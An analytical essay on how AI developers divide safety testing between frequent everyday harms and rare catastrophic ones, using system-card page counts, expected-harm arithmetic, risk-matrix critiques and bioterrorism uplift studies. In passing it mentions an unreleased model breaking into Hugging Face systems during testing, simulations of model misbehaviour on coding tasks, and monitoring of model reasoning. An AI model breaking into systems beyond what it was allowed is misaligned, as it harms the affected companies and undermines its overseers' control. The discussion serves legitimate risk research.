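# Frequency, severity and the division of AI safety testing between everyday and catastrophic harms

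## What safety tests cover and what users actually ask

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers before releasing them. These planned tests, called evaluations, probe what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers report the results in a system card, a long document published with the model. They cannot test everything with equal care, so they divide the work by harm category, such as self-harm, fraud or biological weapons. The division is puzzling because some of the most intensive testing goes to harms that have rarely or never happened, such as an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, while harmful use of chatbots mostly involves smaller and far more common harms.

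Frequency is how often a harm occurs in a stated period, or its probability in that period if it is rare. Severity is how bad one occurrence is, measured in a stated unit such as deaths or money. An everyday harm occurs often and affects one or a few people each time. For example, a chatbot might give someone in crisis a reply that makes things worse, or draft a scam message that costs a retiree their savings. A catastrophic harm is a single event, or a tightly linked chain of events, that kills thousands of people or does comparable economic damage. Many harms fall between the two, such as an attack that shuts down one hospital's computers for a week.

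### What testing effort consists of

Testing uses several scarce resources, most obviously expert time. The biosecurity group SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant, running without the separate filters that normally surround the model, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every one. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Specialists were needed to design that test and to see why the result mattered.

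Trials with people need specialists both as participants and as graders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from one that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Other evaluations mainly need computing power. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to see how often the model would misbehave.

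Leadership attention is harder to see from outside. A developer's safety framework directs that attention. The framework is a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process regularly brings the harms the framework covers to these people's attention, while other harms have to be raised with them some other way.

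### Testing what a model can do and testing how it answers

A capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable a harm, regardless of whether users ask for that help. Testers usually want the model not to refuse during these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards for general release, and Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to see what the public will encounter. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to create a new kind of weapon.

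Tests of how a model answers harmful requests start with things people type. OpenAI builds its main set from difficult conversations in real use and reports the share of replies and actions that stay within its policies. In some of the self-harm conversations, no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. A refusal may be the right result in these tests, although it would interfere with a capability evaluation.

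This difference matters for the puzzle because capability evaluations do not consider how often users ask for something. Testing whether a model can design a pathogen may be worthwhile even if no user has ever asked it to. Tests of a model's answers are closer to actual use, but they do not reflect frequency either. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". It gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18, which cover topics such as eating disorders, emotional reliance and self-harm. A system card can therefore report how well a model handles a difficult conversation about self-harm without showing how many such conversations take place.

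### What fills the flagged traffic

Sexual content is by far the most common reason that automatic filters flagged messages as possibly harmful in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of real chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Harassment and violence also appear, and self-harm makes up a much smaller share. The filters had no category for weapon-making or hacking, so we can't tell from these collections how rare such requests are. Much of the flagged sexual material is also probably fiction or role-play that hurts nobody. Even so, a developer that tested in proportion to flags would devote most of its effort to sexual content and very little to pathogens.

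### OpenAI's rule for choosing what to track

The clearest published rule for departing from frequency is in the framework that OpenAI revised in April 2025. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company then makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to a severe harm.
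- **Measurable.** Testers can build or adopt capability evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold of severe harm.
- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example) could not bring about the outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

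A risk has to pass all five. Three areas did so in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures these for every release the framework covers. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development too.

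OpenAI does not track a risk on the basis of severity alone. Nuclear and radiological weapons could contribute to severe harm, but they are among the "Research Categories" because they do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Within a tracked category, OpenAI does use severity to set priorities, putting biological evaluations before chemical ones because biological threats could be worse.

None of the five criteria concerns how often a harm occurs. "Plausible" comes closest, but it requires only a causal path, which can exist for an event with a one-in-ten chance per decade or a one-in-a-million chance. The criteria also determine which risks OpenAI tracks, but not how many hours or how much computing each should get. OpenAI adds that its wider safety work deals with many harms below the threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate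 with their magnitude". This is a reason to give weight to severity, but it leaves open how much weight to give and what to do when the probability is tiny or unknown.

The definition of severe harm, thousands of people dead or gravely injured, also doesn't require that a single event harm them all. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, does include that condition. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower, but most everyday harms still fall short of it because each incident involves so few people.

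OpenAI may soon change its rules, having announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework on August 18, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and to an unreleased model's break-in during testing at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The five criteria seem to have survived so far, with no replacement apparently public by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, still applied the old Critical threshold and linked to the 2025 update. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, keeps the same three tracked categories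 and two levels.

### Counting pages

System cards give a rough idea of how effort is divided in practice, which a rule about which risks to track does not. The table shows the number of pages in each part of the Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card of September 2026, and the number of tests with their own heading. Each part is counted up to the page before the next one starts.

| Part of the card | Pages | Tests with their own heading |
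|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | 4 |
| Autonomy and AI research | 9 | 4 |
| Risk process and alignment risk update | 6 | – |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | 9 |
| **Catastrophic categories, total** | **45** | **17** |
| Harmful requests in general | 5 | 3 |
| Child safety | 2 | 1 |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | 4 | 2 |
| Bias, political even-handedness and elections | 7 | 3 |
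| **Everyday categories, total** | **18** | **9** |

On this count, the catastrophic categories get two and a half times as many pages as the everyday ones and nearly twice as many tests. Chemical and biological weapons alone take up four times as much space as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders combined. Fraud has no heading of its own. The successor card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seems to have kept this arrangement, since the outline Mowshowitz follows has biological threats, cyberattacks and harmful requests under the same section numbers as before.

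The ratio depends heavily on which pages count as everyday and which as catastrophic. Most hacking is small-scale crime, and if the cyber pages are counted as everyday, the totals are almost equal, at 31 and 32. Another 49 pages deal with alignment, which is whether the model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. Anyone who thinks misalignment could end in catastrophe will add those to the 45 pages on catastrophic harms, which makes the ratio about five to one. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is difficult to classify for the same reason. According to its table of contents, tests of answers to harmful requests, including those for teenagers, take up six pages. Alignment and the related question of whether humans can monitor the model's reasoning take up 51, and none of these pages are in the part on the tracked categories, which begins on page 71.

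Even once the categories are settled, page counts are a poor measure of effort. One page may report an automated test that ran overnight, and another a trial that occupied dozens of specialists. Work done after release barely appears in the page counts, which probably hides more of the effort on everyday harms, because those are the harms developers can find and correct in live traffic. Outside testing can also take much more work than one would guess from the few pages it gets. To assess Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used its own tests, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, but the system card includes only a summary.

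Spending would be a better guide, but no large developer appears to publish its safety budget by harm category. The closest available figure comes from OpenAI's August announcement, which Constantin reports as saying that new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs wherever it runs. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its most capable models. The added cost doesn't cover evaluations, and OpenAI did not divide it by type of harm.

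Developers do test for everyday harms, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they divide their effort between everyday and catastrophic harms. But the split clearly does not follow frequency. A developer that went by frequency would not give biological weapons four times as many pages as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and would have little reason to recruit expert teams to attempt projects that hardly any user will ever ask about.

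## Expected harm: multiplying frequency by severity

Frequency is only half of what matters, because a harm that happens once can be far worse than one that happens every day. Expected harm combines the two. It is the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the ways the harm can occur. The formula in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, is

E(d) = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

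Each p is the probability that one scenario happens in a year, and each d is the damage it would do. For a harm that happens many times a year, the number of incidents per year replaces p. The result is damage per year, in the same unit as d, such as euros or deaths.

In an invented example, harm category A consists of 10 million incidents a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Category B is an event that would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year.

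| Category | Frequency | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000,000 incidents a year | 0.0001 deaths per incident | 1,000 deaths a year |
| B | 0.001 events a year | 1,000,000 deaths per event | 1,000 deaths a year |

Category A might be bad medical advice from chatbots, and category B an engineered epidemic. A kills around 1,000 people every year, so it leaves grieving families, lawsuits and statistics. B would probably leave none of these for a long time, since there is about a 90% chance that a century passes without it.

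A and B have equal expected harm, although a developer that considered only frequency would ignore B and one that considered only severity would ignore A. Their equal expected harm justifies testing B far more than its share of user requests would, but not more than A. A developer that wants to test B more than A needs different estimates of frequency or severity, or a further argument.

The argument for dividing effort by expected harm has three premises:

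1. People can express different harms in one unit.
2. They can estimate the probabilities well enough for the multiplication to mean something.
3. Testing effort should be proportional to the result.

This approach is not specific to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 for the advice that organisations should rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then divide their mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm.

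### Different harms in one unit

A and B are easy to compare because both are measured in deaths. Real categories are harder to compare because fraud mostly costs money, harassment causes distress, and a pathogen kills. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs its victims $5 billion a year. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, that loss is as bad as 1,000 deaths, and fraud does as much expected harm as A or B. At $10 million a death, it is half as bad. No experiment can settle which figure is right, but any split of a developer's budget between fraud and pathogens implies some dollar value for a life, whether or not anyone writes it down.

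Many researchers grade the severity of each harm instead of putting a price on it. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of how models answer dangerous scientific questions, the score for an answer is proportional to a severity grade from 1 to 5, so the worst kind of hazard counts five times as much as the mildest. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test, gives severe uses of AI a weight of 3, moderate ones 2 and mild ones 1.

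Such grades may be good enough for comparing two models on the same questions, but they fail badly in an expected-harm calculation. One event in category B kills a million people, while an average incident in A causes a ten-thousandth of a death, so B's event is ten billion times as severe. On a scale from 1 to 5, A's incident gets a 1 and B's event gets a 5, which reduces that ratio to five. Multiplying frequency by grade then gives A 10 million points a year and B 0.005. A appears two billion times as bad as B, although their expected harm is equal.

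Verbal scales also have trouble with category B. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades answers by combining severity with the likelihood of real harm. It describes a harm as "Negligible" if its likelihood is extremely low and as "High" if its worst-case severity is high, so category B fits both descriptions.

### Risk matrices

Companies and governments often combine frequency and severity in a risk matrix instead of multiplying them. The matrix is a grid with bands of frequency along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a priority in each cell, usually shown as green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and it sometimes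 rates the smaller risk higher.

*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the reason geometrically. If probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, points with the same expected harm lie on a curve, because a higher probability makes up for a lower severity. The cells have straight edges, so the curves cut across them. In a grid with two bands on each side, divided at 0.5, a risk with probability 0.55 and severity 0.55 lands in the top cell, with an expected harm of 0.30. A risk with probability 0.45 and severity 0.95 gets only a middle rating, although its expected harm is 0.43.

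*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example of Cox's about two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating. The ten-pound spill gets the higher severity rating, so it ranks as the greater risk. But the one-ounce leak adds up to about 52 pounds a week, five times as much. Once a harm is in the top frequency band, any further increase in frequency doesn't change its rating. A matrix can therefore understate the kind of frequent, minor harm that grades from 1 to 5 can exaggerate.

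Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than a random choice, when more frequent risks tend to be less severe. Harms from chatbots seem to follow this pattern.

Even a well-designed matrix rates both A and B green, the same as a harm that is both rare and trivial. Cox proved that if a matrix meets three modest consistency rules (one is that every red cell must contain greater risks than any green cell), the whole lowest-frequency row and the whole lowest-severity column must be green. B falls in that row and A in that column. Multiplying the actual frequency and severity avoids these errors, if both numbers are available.

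### Probabilities of things that have never happened

The 0.1% in category B is stipulated. For a real catastrophe without precedent, a sceptic can object that any such figure is a guess, and that multiplying it by a million gives an expected harm that is also a guess.

A decade without B is weak evidence of how likely B is. The probability of such a decade is about 90% if B's yearly chance is 1%, 99% if the chance is 0.1%, and 99.9% if it is 0.01%. B's expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year at the highest of these chances and 100 at the lowest, compared with 1,000 for A, so a quiet decade does little to show whether B is ten times as bad as A or a tenth as bad.

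Engineers estimate the frequency of rare accidents with probabilistic risk assessment, which rose to prominence during the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power. They split an accident into steps for which some evidence exists, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, multiply along each path and add up the paths. A nuclear engineer can't count meltdowns at a new plant, but has failure records for pumps and valves. For category B, one path might start with five groups a year that try to cause an epidemic. If one in ten has the people and materials, one in ten of those makes a working pathogen, and one in fifty of those escapes detection and kills a million people, the path produces 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001 events a year. Police records can help estimate the number of attempts, and AI evaluations can help estimate the chance of making the pathogen. Researchers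 have built models of this kind for AI-assisted bioterrorism.

Much of the evidence is indirect. Related experience is often the main evidence for rare, severe events, according to the summary of UCLA's 2001 *Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment*. Analysts combine this experience with direct observations using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

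The method's record in nuclear power is mixed. According to *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, reactors had 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one per 1,300 reactor-years. Probabilistic assessments estimate one per 10,000 to 100,000. Part of the gap may arise because the assessments cover particular plants, while the accident record covers all plants, including old designs. Still, a similar underestimate would raise B's expected deaths from 1,000 to 10,000 or more. American regulators kept the method after the Fukushima accident. In a paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on whether the method is still needed now that real accident data exist, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) call it an important tool for supporting decisions.

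AI is harder to assess than a reactor. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers cannot easily split a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed. They keep the method but have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and write down the assumptions behind each choice.

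Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, address the deeper objection that AI failures arise from interactions between technology and society rather than from parts breaking at random. They reply that this is also true of nuclear plants and aircraft, where engineers use risk estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, are more cautious. They consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions, and recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger safeguards.

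Rough estimates can still be useful. If B's yearly chance is plausibly between 0.01% and 1%, B deserves serious testing at every point in that range, but the range is too wide to show whether B deserves more testing than A. A developer that declines to estimate the chance still implies an estimate by how it divides its testing. If effort should be proportional to expected harm, a developer that gave B two and a half times the effort of A, roughly the ratio of pages in the Claude system card, would be acting as if B's yearly chance were 0.25%. Paté-Cornell observes in a paper for the Hoover Institution that people usually replace the number with an adjective such as "small", which can't be multiplied by severity to calculate expected harm.

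### What 272 experts expect

When researchers can't count events or model them well, they can ask specialists. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers in the next round. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. It covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, weapons and cyberattacks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

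For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that it might cause within five years. The researchers defined every level for ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The levels for physical harm and financial loss were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
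| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest chance at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. In a second scenario, with practical and cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

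These figures are very high compared with category B's 0.1% a year, which comes to about 0.5% over five years, a twentieth of the 10% mark. If the experts were right and meant events like B, the expected harm from catastrophic events would be much greater than that from category A.

But "catastrophic" has a much broader meaning here. A risk can reach the top level through $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, without a single death. The harm can also accumulate over many events. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some risks already cause more damage than that each year, presumably through many smaller crimes. The ratings of some of the 18 risks may therefore partly reflect the combined effect of everyday harms.

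The scale also implies odd equivalences between human and financial losses. The "substantial" level starts at one casualty or a loss of $1 million, while the "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm.

The study ranks the risks by average level, which makes the problem worse. Over five years, A would kill about 5,000 people, so it would score 4. B has the same expected deaths but would average only 1.02, because it would score 1 with a probability of 99.5% and 5 otherwise. The study's top five risks all score between 3.44 and 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%.

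Saeri and colleagues also warn that their participants are specialists without a proven record in forecasting, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Worried people may also have been more likely to volunteer, they say. They present the averages as a summary of what experts believe. They add that the results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a difference that large is more than enough to change the choice between A and B.

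### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are standard sets of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely solely or mainly on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or industry standards. One author classified the benchmarks and a second checked the results. Yu and colleagues treat the exact counts as indicative.

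On a pass-fail test, a crude insult and a working bomb recipe can each count as one failure. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), by three Microsoft researchers, uses prompts and responses that people had labelled on a four-level severity scale to show how much detail pass-fail scoring loses. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36%, and worse in 3%. A single failure rate cannot distinguish a model that gives a milder response to a dangerous request from one that complies in full.

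Yu and colleagues propose a formula to bring frequency back in:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model declines, and prevalence is the category's share of real use. The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from the WildChat conversations.

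Their main table contains an error. For violence and extremism it lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which give about 0.0015, but the result beside them is 0.0115. For sexual content the listed figures give about 0.009, and the result beside them is 0.0012. Appendix C.1 of the same paper clears this up. The main table has the refusal rates of these two categories the wrong way round, and their results as well. The appendix figures fit the formula:

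| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

The four categories have fairly similar refusal rates. When prevalence is included, however, unrefused sexual content is almost ten times as frequent as unrefused violent content and about a thousand times as frequent as unrefused self-harm content. These comparisons measure only frequency, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a rare catastrophe may matter more than a common, mild harm. Their formula also can't be applied to category B, because WildChat has no prevalence figure for weapons and a single successful user would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

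The authors add severity in a worked example about copyright, for a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the 1% of queries that try to get around a model's safeguards, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year and $31,591 in damages. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. However, expected harm requires the mean award, and the $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to a typical award. The authors report that awards two standard deviations below and above the middle are $345 and $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their mean is more than ten times the figure used.

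Yu and colleagues come closest to a full calculation in their own benchmark, which covers mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They combine an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have asked AI for mental-health advice with assumptions about how often teenagers ask, on which platform and about which problem. They measure severity with a clinical scale that experts converted into numbers from 0 to 1. A language model then graded how far each reply fell short of good counselling, and its grades exactly matched a human expert's on 77% of 30 sampled replies.

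On suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model. The difference comes from platform share, which the authors put at 59% for OpenAI's model and 3% for Anthropic's. They caution that the burden is meant for setting priorities, not for estimating how many teenagers come to harm. It could help a regulator see whose failures reach the most people. It is less useful to OpenAI for dividing its own tests among mental-health problems, because a larger platform share raises the estimate for all of them alike.

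### From expected harm to effort

The third premise, that effort should follow expected harm, is open to doubt even if every number is correct. How effort should be divided depends on both the size of each harm and how much of it another hour of testing would prevent. Saeri and colleagues concede that they asked how dangerous each risk is and not how easy it would be to reduce.

A developer that goes by expected harm alone considers only the average. It has to treat about a thousand deaths every year and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths as interchangeable, and many people would not. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposed a fuller definition of risk as a "set of triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Under that definition, these are different risks with the same average.

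## How much of the harm AI adds

Expected harm counts everything in a category, including what would happen if nobody had built the model. Fraud and bad medical advice are much older than chatbots, and biosecurity specialists worried about deliberate epidemics long before AI could discuss virology. A developer's choices affect only part of that total, so the figure that should guide them is a difference:

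added harm = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

In the invented example, categories A and B each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose 900 of the people who die in A after bad advice from a chatbot would otherwise have followed equally bad advice from a website. Chatbots then add 100 deaths. Suppose also that the yearly chance of B, the engineered epidemic, would be 0.02% without AI instead of 0.1%. That leaves 200 expected deaths without AI, so AI adds 800. A developer that counts only the deaths AI adds would treat B as eight times as important as A. The order would reverse if the people in A would otherwise have seen a doctor and the attackers in B already had everything they needed.

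Counterfactual uplift is how much more able a person is to cause harm with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. This leads to harm only if some of the people who gain the ability want to use it. Uplift is easier to measure than that intent, because researchers can give a model to one group, withhold it from another and compare how well they do.

### Marginal risk

In debates about AI, the difference usually goes by the name "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked it out for open models, which anyone can download and run. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises, had already asked people to judge open models against closed ones or against older technology. Kapoor and colleagues turned this advice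 into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One problem was that researchers showed that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information was already online. Kapoor and colleagues said that none of the six studies, on its own, showed that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong. They also pointed to two early studies in which language models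 gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack.

The framework does not favour catastrophic harms. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases and found more added risk in the everyday one. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk that would be hard to defend against.

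### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated both terms of the subtraction for one kind of catastrophe. The scenario is an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people and that an individual, or a group of up to five, starts deliberately without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies six quantities:

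- the number of people with enough education and money to try
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who would also get past practical obstacles and the police
- the share who would want to try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Without advanced AI, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people in the world have the ability. Very few of them would use it. The assumed rate is 0.3 per million a year among people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and lower for everyone else. That gives roughly a 1% chance of an attack in any year. About one attack in five would become an epidemic, with an average toll of 2.5 million. The result is a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. (These are medians of many simulated runs, so they don't multiply exactly.)

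Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two capability thresholds. In the first, a randomised trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. In the second, AI helps these graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. If AI crosses both thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, the number of people with the ability grows elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, to about 1%, because Righetti assumes that most of the newly able people are less inclined to attack than the specialists. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year, with a 90% interval from 1,200 to 305,000.

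Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. For the scenario with AI, their medians were lower than Righetti's figures:

| Whose estimate | Yearly chance, without and with AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% and 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% and 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
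| The six specialists | 0.2% and 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate of added harm, but it shows how sensitive that estimate is to the baseline. Righetti's estimate of the deaths with AI is twice the specialists', and Righetti's estimate of the deaths AI adds is six times theirs. The specialists expect fewer deaths with AI and more without it, and both differences lower their estimate of the deaths AI adds.

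The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate survey, 46 specialists and 22 forecasters who had not seen the estimates predicted a similar increase, from about 0.3% a year to about 2%. Righetti suspects these figures are higher partly because they include laboratory accidents.

An ability test settles little by itself, because expected deaths in the model also depend on how many people attempt attacks. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million also wants to attack each year, expected deaths pass 100,000. Righetti's scenario includes a modest increase in attempts. It doubles the rate among people without biology doctorates, on the reasoning that more people will try something they expect to succeed at. The rate at which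 people turn to such attacks is among the inputs with the weakest evidence, and no evaluation of an AI model can supply it.

### What trials with novices found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of the laboratory step, run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

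Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is too small to show whether AI helped. The team had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a later analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

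Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had set the threshold at a rise of ten percentage points. The trial does not show a rise that large, but doesn't quite rule one out. Taking the control group's 6.6% as given, a ten-point rise would mean that 16.6% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, and the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 2% to 17%. The comparison is loose in any case, because Righetti's hypothetical participants are graduates with three months and $100,000 to complete the whole process, while most of Active Site's were undergraduates who practised separate tasks with the materials and equipment already in place.

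A computer-based study found much more uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

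Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better models can't explain the gap. The kind of work participants did probably can explain it. A chatbot can answer a written question outright, so a participant could do well by copying. On many of Zhang's benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. In a laboratory, the participant still has to carry out the advice by hand, and both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to separate questions, while Active Site's main measure required participants to complete three long tasks in a row, so failing any one of them meant failing the whole measure.

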